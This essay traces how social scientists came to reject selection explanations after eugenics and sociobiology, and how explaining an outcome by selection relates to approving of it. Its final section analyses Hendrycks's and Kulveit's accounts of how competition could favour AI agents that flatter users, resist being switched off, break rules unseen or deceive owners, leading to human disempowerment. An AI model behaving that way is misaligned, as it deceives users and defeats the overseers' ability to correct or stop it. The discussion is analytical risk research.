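Boas held that the cause had to be cultural unless somebody conclusively proved a biological explanation. Kroeber declared in 1915 that "heredity cannot be allowed to have acted any part in history". *If there is nothing beyond the organic…* (Kronfeldner, 2009) shows that he meant this as a rule rather than a finding. He treated the equal inborn capacities of human groups as an assumption that historians had to make, although nobody had proved or disproved it. His reason was professional, since without this assumption a historian's work became "a vitiated mixture of history and biology".

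New evidence changed some minds. In 1923 Carl Brigham, a psychologist at Princeton, argued from army intelligence tests that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were inferior. He withdrew the conclusion in 1930, saying that existing tests could not support comparisons between national groups.

In 1935 Otto Klineberg, a psychologist at Columbia, tested a selection explanation. Black children in northern cities scored higher on intelligence tests than black children in the South, and some psychologists supposed that the more intelligent families had moved north. Klineberg looked up the school records of southern children who later moved, and found that they had done no better than those who stayed. In New York, scores tended to rise with the number of years a child had lived in the city. Living conditions and schooling therefore explained the gap much better than selective migration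 did. Klineberg may have hoped for this result, but he could have found the opposite.

The politics that Degler describes also differs from revulsion at war, because hopes for racial equality were influencing Boas's work well before 1914. Boas questioned the ranking of races by mental ability in 1894, and in 1906 he told graduates of Atlanta University, a black institution, about the achievements of African civilizations.

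### The effect of two wars

The First World War did turn some scholars against using biology in social science, as we would expect if political revulsion led them to give up selection arguments. In 1918 Ralph Barton Perry wanted to end all association between biology and social science. Two years later the sociologist Erville Woods complained that his discipline had been "extravagant in its professions of indebtedness to biology", and that people had used biology to defend greed. Bowler adds that the war made some thinkers doubt the idea of progress, which had been much of evolution's appeal.

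But revulsion strong enough to change two disciplines should have left more trace in their journals. In his first search, Hodgson found no article or review from 1925 to 1931 that used the term "social Darwinism". The term's absence could also mean that the critics had already won. Harry Barnes, an American sociologist and historian, wrote in 1932 that the interests of biological sociologists thirty years earlier were now "thorough anachronisms".

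Sociologists also kept borrowing from biology after the war. Robert Park and Ernest Burgess, at the University of Chicago, treated competition as a basic social process in their 1921 textbook, which students used for decades. They and their colleagues also took the terms "invasion" and "succession" from plant ecology to describe cities. For example, shops and warehouses might spread into a street of houses because businesses could pay more for the land. This comes close to a selection explanation, since uses that cannot cover the price of the land disappear from the district. Park and Burgess evidently did not think the war had made such ideas shameful.

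Social scientists began to abandon selection arguments before the Nazi period, which later gave their rejection of those arguments much of its moral force. By 1938, when the American Anthropological Association resolved that anthropology provided no scientific basis for racial discrimination, Boas's students had held leading posts in the discipline for years.

### Guarding a new discipline

The timing in anthropology closely fits the explanation that social scientists gave up selection arguments to establish the boundaries of their disciplines. Kroeber's 1901 doctorate in anthropology was Columbia's first and only the ninth in the United States, and he went on to build the department at Berkeley. Kronfeldner describes a dispute that shows why Kroeber felt threatened.

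In 1916 the newly founded National Research Council began to organize a committee on anthropology. William Holmes, who chose the members, and Aleš Hrdlička, a physical anthropologist, considered the study of culture unscientific and wanted to keep Boas and his students from controlling the committee. The council's director dropped Boas because he campaigned against the war. Madison Grant, a wealthy author of racist books, offered money in return for a seat and got one. In February 1918 the director chose the geneticist Charles Davenport, who led the American eugenics movement, to represent anthropology on a larger division of the council.

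In these years Kroeber wrote as if biologists had taken over one field and now meant to take over history. He proposed dividing the work, with biologists studying heredity and anthropologists studying culture. Thomas Hunt Morgan, a leading American geneticist, accepted much the same division in 1924. In 1952 Kroeber conceded that he had given individuals too small a role in his early essays. He explained that he had been trying to win recognition for culture as a system independent of biological explanation.

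Kroeber's professional and political motives can't be separated in this dispute, because his rivals for posts and funds included eugenicists and racists. The two motives are easier to separate in Parsons's case. Hodgson points out that Parsons made no distinction between Ward, a critic of eugenics, and Ross, who had warned of "race suicide". He wanted to demote both, along with every other American sociologist who had drawn on Darwin. If he had been moved mainly by revulsion at eugenics and racism, he would have had reason to spare Ward. He also returned to evolutionary ideas in 1964, when sociology's status as a separate discipline was no longer in doubt.

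A new discipline can establish itself without rejecting biology. Keller and Park both proposed using biological ideas to make sociology a respectable science. The wish for independence explains why Kroeber and Parsons wanted to separate social science from biology, but not why so many colleagues preferred separation to Keller's programme. The egalitarian hopes that Degler describes, together with the poor evidence for racial explanations, probably account for much of that preference.

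Social scientists seem to have abandoned explanations based on selection among customs along with those based on heredity, although few of the arguments against heredity applied to them. Veblen and Keller had not given a detailed case that might have won defenders for selection among customs, and Parsons then defined social Darwinism broadly enough to exclude their work from social science along with eugenics.

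### Race and firms in 1950

In June 1950, the economist Armen Alchian published his selection theory of firms. The next month, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued the first of its statements on race, which anthropologists helped write.

UNESCO's founders wrote in its constitution that a doctrine of racial inequality had helped make the Second World War possible. The committee that wrote UNESCO's 1950 statement on race consisted mostly of social scientists, and the anthropologist Ashley Montagu, a former student of Boas, did much of the drafting. They wrote that race was, for all practical social purposes, less a biological phenomenon than "a social myth". Geneticists and physical anthropologists objected to parts of the text, and in 1951 a second panel, drawn from those fields, wrote a more cautious version. Its members allowed that some inborn mental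 capacities might be more common in one group than another, though nobody had proved it. They also left out the first statement's claim that biology supports an ethic of universal brotherhood.

The revulsion here is openly political, but it is directed at the ranking of races, not at selection. The 1950 committee listed natural selection among the causes of physical differences between populations. It even used selection to argue for equality, writing that human evolution had favored the ability to learn, which all peoples share.

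If scholars had come to dislike selection in general, economists should have avoided it too. Hofstadter's book was six years old when Alchian published his argument, and Edith Penrose soon cited it against him. Yet Milton Friedman used a similar selection argument in 1953, and many other economists adopted it. Hodgson suggests that Alchian and Friedman were responding to Darwinism's new success within biology. That may be so, but sociologists could see that success just as well.

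Sociologists' need to separate their discipline from biology explains the difference better. Economists already had secure departments and a mathematical theory of their own, and nobody was likely to mistake the study of prices for biology. They also had a use for selection that sociologists lacked. In the 1930s and 1940s researchers had asked businessmen how they set prices and hired workers, and few described the calculations that economic theory assumed. If competition removed the firms that made losses, economists could keep the theory despite these answers.

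Politics may also have made selection arguments more appealing to economists. They often took the survival of firms as a sign that markets work well. That conclusion suited Friedman, who favoured free markets, and would have put off many sociologists. So the comparison rules out a general revulsion against selection, but people who already distrusted markets may still have disliked it.

### The dispute over *Sociobiology*

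The Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson published *Sociobiology* in 1975. Most of the book is about animals, but in the last chapter he applied its methods to humans. Early in the book he suggested that sociology and the other social sciences might be "the last branches of biology waiting to be included in the Modern Synthesis", the combination of selection with genetics. Kroeber had feared sixty years earlier that biology would try to absorb the social sciences in this way.

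In November 1975, sixteen critics replied to Wilson in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*. They included his Harvard colleagues Richard Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. They placed Wilson in a line of writers beginning with Spencer, and argued that such theories keep returning because they justify existing privileges of class, race and sex. They wrote that earlier theories of this kind had been an important basis for American sterilization and immigration laws, and for the eugenic policies "which led to the establishment of gas chambers in Nazi Germany". They also made scientific objections, including that Wilson had no direct evidence of genes for many of the human traits he discussed.

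Wilson answered in December that the accusations were false and that the critics had read a political message into the book. He quoted a warning he had published two months earlier against the "naturalistic fallacy", which "uncritically concludes that what is, should be". He argued that a genetic tendency could not justify continuing a practice in modern society.

In 1976 a larger group of critics repeated the case in *BioScience*. According to Hodgson, they said that Wilson had opened the door to racism and other doctrines that they linked to social Darwinism. Wilson called this "academic vigilantism". He complained that self-appointed judges were assessing scientists by the judges' own political convictions and punishing the accused with a label that tied them to repellent deeds of the past. At a scientific meeting in Washington in 1978, protesters accused him of genocide and poured water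 over his head.

Wilson had explicitly rejected the moral claim he was accused of making, which was a good answer to that charge. But his warning could not control how readers reasoned, so he had a weaker answer to the critics' worry about how other people would use his theory.

The dispute shows that thirty years after the war, the memory of eugenics could still make it personally damaging to offer a selection argument. This may help explain why social scientists stayed away from biology, but the dispute came too late to explain why they left. The best-known critics were biologists, who had no need to protect sociology from their own discipline, and they were attacking biological claims about people. Hannan and Freeman's selection theory of organizations, published in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1977, caused no comparable uproar.

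Hodgson also counted the articles and reviews in his database that mentioned both sociobiology and social Darwinism. He found seven from 1975 to 1979 and 33 from the 1980s. Only a minority of them dismissed sociobiology as social Darwinism revived. Criticism in the journals was milder than in the protests, although the count cannot include articles that people decided not to write.

### What surveys have found

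In 2014 Mark Horowitz, William Yaworsky and Kenneth Kickham reported a survey in which 155 sociologists specializing in theory were sharply divided over whether evolution helps to explain human behaviour. So sociologists no longer generally reject evolutionary explanations, at least among theorists who answer such surveys.

In 2019 the same three researchers published a survey of about 300 anthropologists in American graduate programmes. The survey covered evolutionary explanations, the place of political advocacy in research, and several famous controversies in the discipline. Respondents' specialities helped predict their answers, but gender and political orientation were especially important. This fits Degler's view that ideology shapes opinion about biology, but it does not show that anyone is afraid of a label, because politics may affect which evidence people find convincing as well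 as what they dare to say.

A 2024 study by Cory Clark and colleagues came closer to measuring fear. They surveyed 470 psychology professors in the United States about ten controversial claims, including the claim that evolution produced psychological differences between men and women. Professors who were more confident that the claims were true said they censored themselves more. Almost all respondents worried that they would face social sanctions if they stated their own beliefs.

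The study is good evidence that some academics keep quiet about biological explanations, which suggests that published work understates support for them. But psychologists may differ from sociologists, and the claims concerned sensitive subjects such as race and sex. None of these surveys measured attitudes to selection among firms, churches or customs. A sociologist who rejects an evolutionary explanation of sex differences may not object to Hannan and Freeman's account of labour unions.

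### Whether the label has deterred research

Hodgson argues that the label "Social Darwinism" has held back Darwinian ideas throughout social science. As evidence, he cites Nelson and Winter's 1982 book on economic change, which depends on selection but mentions Darwin only once. He also cites a 2003 discussion of evolutionary economics by Peter Murmann and colleagues, which mentions Darwinism once and selection several times. In a 2018 collection on the same subject, edited by Nelson and others, he finds selection mentioned only in an aside and missing from the index.

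Nelson and Winter are a poor example of scholars who avoided Darwin for fear of being associated with Social Darwinism. They wrote in their opening chapter that they had "borrowed basic ideas from biology", and joked that economists were entitled to do so because Malthus had stimulated Darwin's thinking. Winter had already used "natural selection" in the title of a 1964 article about firms. They also had other reasons to say little about Darwin, since they admired Schumpeter and considered their own theory Lamarckian.

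The covert use of selection concepts also weakens Hodgson's case. If economists went on studying selection under other names, the label changed their vocabulary more than their research. The change in vocabulary could still do some harm, because people who study the survival of firms, unions and churches using different terms may not notice that they face the same problems, such as how to tell selection from imitation.

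The timing does not suggest that the label "Social Darwinism" was a very powerful deterrent either. Campbell, Hannan and Freeman, and Boyd and Richerson published their main works on selection in society while use of the label was rising, though there might have been more such work without the label.

Hodgson describes his evidence that scholars worry about the label as anecdotal. He recognizes that social scientists can have sound scholarly reasons for caution, but he deliberately leaves these aside. A sociologist who had read Elster or Giddens, for example, might avoid selection explanations without thinking about eugenics. Because Hodgson doesn't compare these motives, he cannot say how much the label contributed to the avoidance of selection explanations.

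Researchers could find better evidence in university archives, where drafts and letters might show whether particular authors removed references to Darwin and whether a colleague or an editor had advised it. Old referee reports, where journals have kept them, would show how often reviewers cited eugenics or Nazism in objecting to manuscripts about firms or customs. Neither source would reveal projects that cautious people never began, so it would also be useful to interview scholars who left the field.

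Researchers could use text analysis to tell whether social scientists stopped using selection reasoning or just cited Darwin less, if they searched for both the reasoning and his name. Suppose a sample of sociology articles from one decade includes 100 that explain something by differences in survival or copying, and 60 of those cite Darwin. If a later sample of the same size includes 100 such articles but only 20 cite him, authors still use the idea as often but cite Darwin less. If it includes only 30 such articles and 18 cite him, use of the idea has declined, but the share citing Darwin is still 60%.

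An experiment could measure how the term "natural selection" affects reviewers today. Researchers could send reviewers the same short paper on why some firms survive, using "natural selection" in half the copies and "differential survival" in the rest. They would need nearly 400 reviewers for each version to reliably detect a fall in favourable verdicts from 50% to 40%. They could also test a third version that uses "natural selection" but states that survival does not imply merit. This would show whether reviewers were reacting to the theory or to the approval of survivors they expected to come with it.

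## Whether explaining an outcome by selection leads people to approve of it

Critics of *Sociobiology* feared that people who accepted a selection explanation of inequality would come to think inequality was right. Wilson replied that this would be bad reasoning. Both could be correct, because people often draw conclusions that do not follow. Even if a selection explanation does not imply that inequality is right, only evidence about people can show whether accepting the explanation leads them to approve of inequality.

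### Spencer's argument from evolved conduct

Spencer did not think that whatever survives is good. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends, and he called conduct more evolved when it served life better. A microscopic animal that swims at random soon starves or gets eaten, while an octopus can find food and avoid danger. The most evolved conduct, in his view, lengthens and enriches a person's own life, raises children successfully, and lets other people do the same. War violates the last condition, so Spencer expected ethical conduct only in peaceful, co-operative societies.

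His argument has roughly four steps:

1. As conduct evolves, it gives longer and fuller lives to the person acting, their children and other people.
2. Such lives contain more pleasure than pain.
3. Conduct is good if its total effects are pleasant.
4. Therefore more evolved conduct is better.

The conclusion follows only because the third step is already a moral claim. Spencer defended that step by arguing that "the good is universally the pleasurable", not by appealing to biology. He did use selection to support the second step, arguing that animals that enjoyed what harmed them would have died out, so the survivors must on the whole enjoy what keeps them alive. This is a reasonable argument about which acts are pleasant, but it does not show that life contains more pleasure than pain, since hunger and fear can keep an animal alive just as well.

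Spencer called his moral conclusions "implications of the Evolution-Hypothesis". In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore replied that the hypothesis implies only that some conduct is more evolved than other conduct. He argued that anyone who treats "more evolved" and "better" as the same thing commits the naturalistic fallacy, his name for defining goodness as some natural property. Whatever the property, Moore argued, we can still sensibly ask whether a thing that has it is good. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

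Moore admitted that Spencer probably did not mean this. Elsewhere Spencer wrote as a hedonist, someone who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself. For a hedonist, how evolved an act is can at most be a sign of its value, and the sign is reliable only if more evolved conduct is always pleasanter. Moore thought this extremely hard to prove, and his point that Spencer had not proved it is stronger than his criticism of Spencer's careless wording. He also suspected Spencer of defining goodness as pleasure, which would be the same fallacy with a different property.

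Later writers, including Wilson, have used "naturalistic fallacy" for any move from what is to what should be. This usage is closer to David Hume's point in 1740 that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from premises that contain no "ought". Someone can make the mistake Hume described without making Moore's mistake about definitions.

The American philosopher and psychologist William James had raised a different difficulty in 1878, in an essay on Spencer's psychology. Spencer described the mind as adjusting an organism to its surroundings, and he measured success by survival. James objected that people also care about affection, play, art, religion and wit, among other things, and would hardly find life tolerable without some of these. Survival is one interest among many, and ranking it above the rest is a choice, not a finding of biology. The objection has less force against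 *The Data of Ethics*, where Spencer valued life for the pleasure in it.

### Huxley against the cosmic process

Huxley attacked the idea of taking moral guidance from selection in "Evolution and Ethics", a lecture he gave at Oxford in May 1893. He argued that a society progresses ethically by combating the "cosmic process", his term for the workings of nature in general and above all the struggle for existence, rather than by imitating it. In his view, the struggle eliminates those who fit their conditions worst, while ethical people try to fit as many as possible to survive.

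He had two main reasons. The first was that "fittest" means only best suited to present conditions. If the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. The second was a reply to people who derived morality from evolution because moral feelings had evolved. Immoral feelings evolved too, he argued, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist".

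The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* heartily agreed with Huxley that people should not copy physical nature, but complained that he had not made his own ethical assumptions fully clear. The complaint was fair, because although Huxley showed that selection cannot supply a moral standard, he said rather little about what does.

Other reviewers thought Huxley had set humanity against nature. Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, thought this conclusion was something like a recantation, coming from the "pioneer and prophet of evolution". Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, feared that if humanity really were at war with nature, humanity might lose. Huxley conceded in a note to the lecture that, strictly speaking, ethical life is itself part of evolution. This does little harm to his argument, because people can use one product of selection against another,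 as when they use evolved intelligence to prevent conception.

The American philosopher John Dewey gave a more searching reply in *Evolution and Ethics* (1898). He argued that the human environment includes other people, so someone who cannot live with others is unfit. He also argued that caring for the weak develops foresight and skills that help the whole group. Dewey was right that selection need not favour ruthlessness, as Darwin and Kropotkin had also seen. But a society may also reward bad conduct. In a slaveholding society, the people best adapted to social life may include the most capable slaveholders, so defining fitness in social terms does not make it a better moral standard.

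### The missing premise

Antibiotic-resistant bacteria become common in a hospital because the drug kills competing strains. This selection explanation is true, but the spread of resistance is not good, and nobody concludes from the explanation that it is. So "selection made X common" cannot by itself imply "X is good".

*Evolution for Everyone*, a 2005 article on teaching evolution, explains why such cases are ordinary. An organism only has to do better than others nearby, not well in any absolute sense, so it can spread while degrading the habitat they all need.

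Explaining an outcome by selection justifies approving of it only if one adds a premise. Several people in this history added one, though not all the same one.

| Added premise | What then follows | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection replaces worse things with better ones | The outcome is an improvement | Carnegie on business; the German officers Kellogg met |
| Interference always does worse than selection | People should leave the outcome alone | Spencer and the early Sumner on poor relief |
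| People ought to bear the results of their own nature and conduct | The outcome is just | Spencer, in *Justice* (1891) |
| A custom that has lasted has probably been useful | People should learn what it does before abolishing it | Campbell on moral traditions |

If the premise about improvement means that selection always improves things, Huxley's example of the lichens refutes it. A defender can still argue that selection improved things in particular cases, for instance that competition among steelmakers made steel cheaper. But then the reason for approval is the cheaper steel, which would be just as good a reason if an engineer had planned the improvement.

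People have inferred too much from the premise that interference does more harm than good. One could accept it and still think the outcome dreadful, just as someone who believed that every cure for poverty made poverty worse could still think poverty dreadful. The premise is also false as a universal claim, since vaccination eradicated smallpox. Whether a policy does more harm than good has to be judged case by case.

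Spencer's premise about justice is openly moral, and some people find it attractive. But it fits poorly with selection, which also rewards luck. Alchian's travellers who happened to choose the road with fuel did nothing to deserve their success, and children don't earn the nature they inherit.

Campbell's premise is the easiest to accept, because it asks for caution and not for approval.

### The politics of the researchers

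Some critics have long suspected that scholars offer selection explanations because they already approve of inequality. Joshua Tybur, Geoffrey Miller and Steven Gangestad published the first quantitative test of this in 2007. They surveyed 168 American doctoral students in psychology online. The 31 who took an evolutionary approach to behaviour were much less conservative than the American public and no more conservative than the other students.

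The survey included so few evolutionists that it could have missed a modest difference. In *How Conservative Are Evolutionary Anthropologists?*, Lyle and Smith (2012) repeated it just before the 2008 presidential election with 271 anthropology graduate students, including 86 who called their approach evolutionary. Among the evolutionists, 88% supported Barack Obama and about 2% identified with the Republican Party, compared with 28% of the public. Nearly all favoured equal marriage rights for gay couples.

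The two groups of anthropologists differed on a few economic questions. On a scale from −3 to +3, support for a significant rise in the minimum wage averaged 1.4 among the evolutionists and 2.0 among the others. The evolutionists also opposed privatizing social security a little less strongly. Both groups were still well to the left of centre on these questions.

Only about a quarter of the people invited took part, and graduate students may not resemble senior scholars. Still, the two surveys make it hard to argue that evolutionary research on behaviour is a conservative project. They do not show how other people use the research and, as Lyle and Smith acknowledge, a left-wing scholar can publish a theory that right-wing readers find useful.

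### Two beliefs that surveys measure

In *Bigotry and the human–animal divide* (2022), Syropoulos, Lifshin and colleagues found that people who accepted evolution showed less prejudice than those who doubted it, whereas the reverse might be expected if learning about evolution made people approve of domination. The paper covers more than 60,000 people in national surveys from 45 countries. In the United States, people who doubted that humans developed from other animals held more prejudiced views of black people, immigrants and gay people. Among Christians in 19 countries of Eastern Europe, doubters were less accepting of Roma. Among Muslims in 25 countries, doubters were less accepting of Christians, and in Israel, doubters were less supportive of peace with the Palestinians.

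The American result remained after the researchers controlled for education, religiosity, political beliefs, income and gender. They suggest that people who see themselves as related to animals also feel closer to other groups of humans. But people who accept evolution may differ from those who reject it in ways the surveys did not measure.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment, described in *People who reject the theory of human evolution tend to have more bigoted attitudes* (Dolan, 2022). They randomly assigned 1,279 Americans to read about human evolution, to read about how money evolved from coins to notes, or to read nothing. Reading about human evolution did not directly reduce prejudice. Readers whom the text persuaded were less prejudiced, but they may have been more open-minded to begin with. Bernhard Leidner, the senior author, says in UMass Amherst's *Disbelief in Human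 Evolution Linked to Greater Prejudice and Racism* that teaching evolution "seems to have side effects" that might make society more harmonious, but the experiment gives little support to that claim.

These surveys also don't measure views about selection. The question in the Eastern European survey was whether living things have evolved over time or have always existed in their present form, and Spencer, Kropotkin and Bernhardi would all have given the same answer.

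Surveys link a different belief, that competition sorts people by worth, to the opposite attitudes. Laurie Rudman and Lina Saud measured this belief in 2020 with eight statements, such as "The fittest members of our society naturally rise to the top". People who agreed were more likely to defend existing inequalities of sex, race and class. The scale predicted this better than two older measures did, one of belief that biology fixes what people are like and one of social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to stand above others. Rudman and Saud suggest this is because the belief both explains a hierarchy and presents it as good.

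Nachtwey and Walther (2023), in *Survival of the fittest in the pandemic age*, gave the same scale to 300 German speakers. Scores correlated at 0.68 with social dominance orientation, so either measure accounts for nearly half the variation in the other. The average score was 2.9 out of 7, so most people leaned towards disagreement. They also wrote statements about disease, such as that it is a natural way to strengthen the immune system and that it would be better not to prevent it. Agreement with these statements was a much better predictor than the general scale of who took fewer precautions against COVID-19.

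The statement about disease shows a weakness of these scales. It joins a claim about nature to approval of the result, so a person who accepts the claim but rejects the approval cannot answer accurately. Similarly, "fittest" in the general scale can mean either most successful or most deserving. Part of the correlation between agreeing with the statements and defending inequality may therefore reflect approval that the statements already contain. People who like hierarchy may also adopt the belief because it suits them, as Hofstadter thought the American middle class had done.

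Other psychologists use "social Darwinism" for a belief that has even less to do with selection. *Who are the ‘social Darwinists’?*, a 2021 article, describes "naive social Darwinism" as the belief that the social world is a competitive jungle. People who hold it think that resources are fixed, that most people are selfish and dishonest, and that success requires ruthlessness. Someone could believe all of this without having heard of Darwin, and none of it requires any type of person or custom to become more common.

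### Experiments on explanations

*Exploring the Effects of the Naturalistic Fallacy* (2012) reports two studies in which people read different explanations of the same behaviour. In the first, participants read either that genes lead people to kill bugs or that experience does. Those who read about genes judged bug killing more morally acceptable, but they did not reliably kill more bugs themselves. In the second, men who read a genetic explanation of why men are more promiscuous than women expressed less interest in long-term commitment than men who read that experience was the cause.

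Both results suggest that people excuse what they think comes from their biology, but comparing two explanations cannot show which one changed people's minds. Suppose people rate an act 4 out of 10 for acceptability when they read nothing, 4 when they read about genes, and 2 when they read about upbringing. The genetic group would look lenient beside the upbringing group, even though reading about genes had not affected its ratings.

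Critics had accused evolutionary psychologists of making excuses for sexual aggression, so two studies tested whether reading evolutionary theories changes how men judge rape and paying for sex. Some men read evolutionary theories, others read theories that attribute such behaviour to society, and a control group read neither. The evolutionary theories had no observable effect, while the social theories made men judge the crimes more harshly. Readers may therefore be more lenient after an evolutionary account than after a social one, even if the evolutionary account does not make them more lenient than they already were.

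A separate experiment, on beliefs about mothers, found reasoning closer to what critics of selection explanations fear. Participants who learned that a feature of mothers had served a function in human history assumed that it was still beneficial. Those who learned that it was beneficial judged that mothers today ought to have it, and became more willing to restrict individual mothers' choices to ensure that they did. People therefore moved from history to obligation through their own assumption that the feature was still useful.

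If people do reason this way, an author can counter it by stating who gained from a trait, who lost by it, and whether conditions have since changed. This would probably help more than a general warning that "is" does not imply "ought", because the doubtful step is often a factual claim about benefit.

All these experiments concern biology, sex or parenthood, and none tests how people respond when they read that a kind of firm or church spread because its rivals closed. Readers might approve less, since few people regard a firm's behaviour as part of human nature, or they might approve more, since many already think that competition rewards good service. Alchian is often misread as having shown that surviving firms are efficient, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

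### Fallacy and precaution

Rejecting a selection explanation because believing it would have bad effects is a mistake in reasoning. Some writers call this the moralistic fallacy, the inference that something is not so because it ought not to be. Whether bankruptcy explains the spread of a business method, for example, depends on what happened to the businesses.

*Not evolved to save the planet, yet capable to promote pro-environmental action* (2025) makes this charge in a dispute over climate change. Some people have used claims about human nature to excuse inaction, and some scholars have responded that researchers should challenge such biological arguments altogether. The charge is fair against anyone who infers that humans have no evolved tendency to overuse resources, but less fair against someone who merely chooses not to emphasize that tendency in a speech. That choice still has a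 drawback, because people who never discuss a tendency cannot plan around it.

Accusing critics of a fallacy can also be a way to avoid answering them. In *Beyond Essentialist Fallacies*, Hufendiek argues that evolutionary psychologists who say their opponents neglect biology for ideological reasons protect themselves from serious criticism. Critics of *Sociobiology*, for example, also made scientific objections, which needed an answer whatever the critics' politics.

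Suspicion is a reasonable precaution when it leads people to look for the added premise. They have good reason to look when an author moves from "survived" to "efficient" or "fittest", or when the explanation concerns the inborn qualities of people a policy would affect. In such cases, the history and the experiment on mothers both suggest that readers may approve of the outcome even if the author has not. There is much less reason to look when researchers count how many labour unions closed and draw no moral from it.

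Eugenicists disapproved of what selection was producing, so checking only for approval would miss some of the worst cases. To argue for compulsory sterilization, they had to add different premises to the selection explanation, namely that poverty showed inferior heredity and that the state was entitled to operate on people without their consent.

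## Selection arguments about AI and human disempowerment

In "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863), Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. Boudry and Friederich observe that many such early predictions assumed that natural selection drives life towards perfection, which made superior machines look like the obvious next stage. Recent writers have mostly dropped this assumption. They argue that selection could favour AI systems, companies and governments that serve people badly, and they want to prevent this outcome.

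### Hendrycks's four premises

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from Lewontin's three conditions and adds a premise about which traits selection will favor. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, is mainly concerned with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own as well as answering questions.

His first premise is that AI systems will vary. He expects many agents instead of a single dominant one, because an army, a bank and a household would each adapt a general model to its own needs. They would also set different limits. One company might tell its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival might tell its agent not to get caught.

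The second premise is that later systems resemble earlier ones. Developers copy code and adjust existing models, and agents can imitate one another. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before.

Third, people copy some systems more than others. Hendrycks illustrates this with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as more websites failed to work in it, and Microsoft replaced it with one built on the same technology as its rival, Google Chrome. This is a clear case of selection among products, but it favored the browser people preferred.

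These three premises are easy to accept because many things satisfy them. Hendrycks lists languages, car designs and musical genres, and doesn't suggest that all of these endanger humanity. His argument that AI is dangerous therefore depends on his fourth premise, that competition will reward traits that harm people.

He gives several reasons for it. An agent that only seems useful can spread as well as one that is useful, so flattering agents will spread if users reward answers they already believe. An agent that is inconvenient to switch off is more likely to keep running. An agent with weak limits has more options than one with strict limits, and it has an advantage whenever breaking a rule helps and nobody notices. Companies that have seen no errors for months will also stop checking their agents' work, because checking takes time.

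Hendrycks then says he thinks most of the mechanisms that make animals co-operate would not protect people from AI. Animals and people return favours, but an AI far more capable than any human would gain little from human favours. Animals help their relatives, but people are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Groups of co-operators can defeat less co-operative groups, as in Darwin's account of loyal tribes, but a group of only AIs would probably do better than one that included people.

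He also doubts that greater intelligence would make AI systems kind. Intelligence would protect people only if moral truths could be discovered by reasoning, those truths were good for humans, and the AIs acted on them.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "selfish". Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour selfish if it helps the AI's own information to spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this. By that definition, a program that puts a clerk out of work behaves selfishly, and so did the power loom when it displaced hand weavers. It is easy to show that selection favours selfishness in this broad sense, but the catastrophe he fears requires something narrower, such as agents that deceive their owners or resist being switched off.

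His historical evidence has a similar gap. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, taught itself to play chess and Go far better, but its play is much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers have given up transparency for performance, but not that competition has favoured systems that work against their users.

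### Breeders who have to compete

Hendrycks explains in an appendix why he sets aside the distinction between artificial and natural selection. Engineers decide which AI systems to build, but competition limits their freedom to choose safe ones. A company that chose the system it considered safest could lose customers to a rival with a faster or cheaper one. He concludes that on this view "nearly all industrial AI development" proceeds by natural selection.

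Hendrycks is right that deliberate choice is compatible with selection, but the result depends heavily on who chooses and what they want. Wolves and sheepdogs are both products of selection, but only sheepdogs, which people bred for the work, are safe to keep near a flock. Similarly, if customers want agents that obey them, competition between companies may favour obedience. Hendrycks treats natural selection and deliberate selection as one, which makes it harder to see that his fourth premise depends on what buyers want and can check.

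Hendrycks wants people to resist the selection process that could disempower them. Some prominent technologists have welcomed the prospect of AI replacing humanity, a view known as successionism. Hendrycks mentions Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and argues that such thinkers confuse evolution with progress. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar that now makes them ill, and a tendency to distrust strangers. It also produces arms races that leave neither side better off, and he thinks AIs caught in such a race might suffer too.

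Like Huxley in 1893, Hendrycks therefore treats selection as something to work against, and he favors extensive intervention over laissez-faire. He proposes safety research, inspection of the internal workings of AI systems, and regulation like that of aircraft. He also suggests an alliance of co-operating AIs to restrain dangerous ones, and agreements between companies and nations to reduce the pressure to compete. He would withhold rights from AIs for several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems survive.

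### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI gradually replaces them. This could happen even if no AI rebels or deceives anybody.

Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on people's work. They consider this dependence the more important reason, and easy to overlook because nobody has seen a large society without it.

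In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of the economy. Shops sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers get their money from work. If AI did the work, companies would have less reason to produce what people want. In a milder scenario, people live well on dividends or state payments but control a shrinking share of the economy. In a harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

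Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future with "rentier states", whose rulers live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police could depend on its citizens even less.

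Their account of culture is openly Darwinian and draws on Boyd and Richerson. Harmful ideas can spread, but those that ruined their followers have tended to disappear with them. This limit weakens once AI systems can also produce and pass on ideas.

One of their examples is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This is a good example of inheritance without a human follower. But companies usually adjust their public models to suppress the character, so people are selecting against it with some success.

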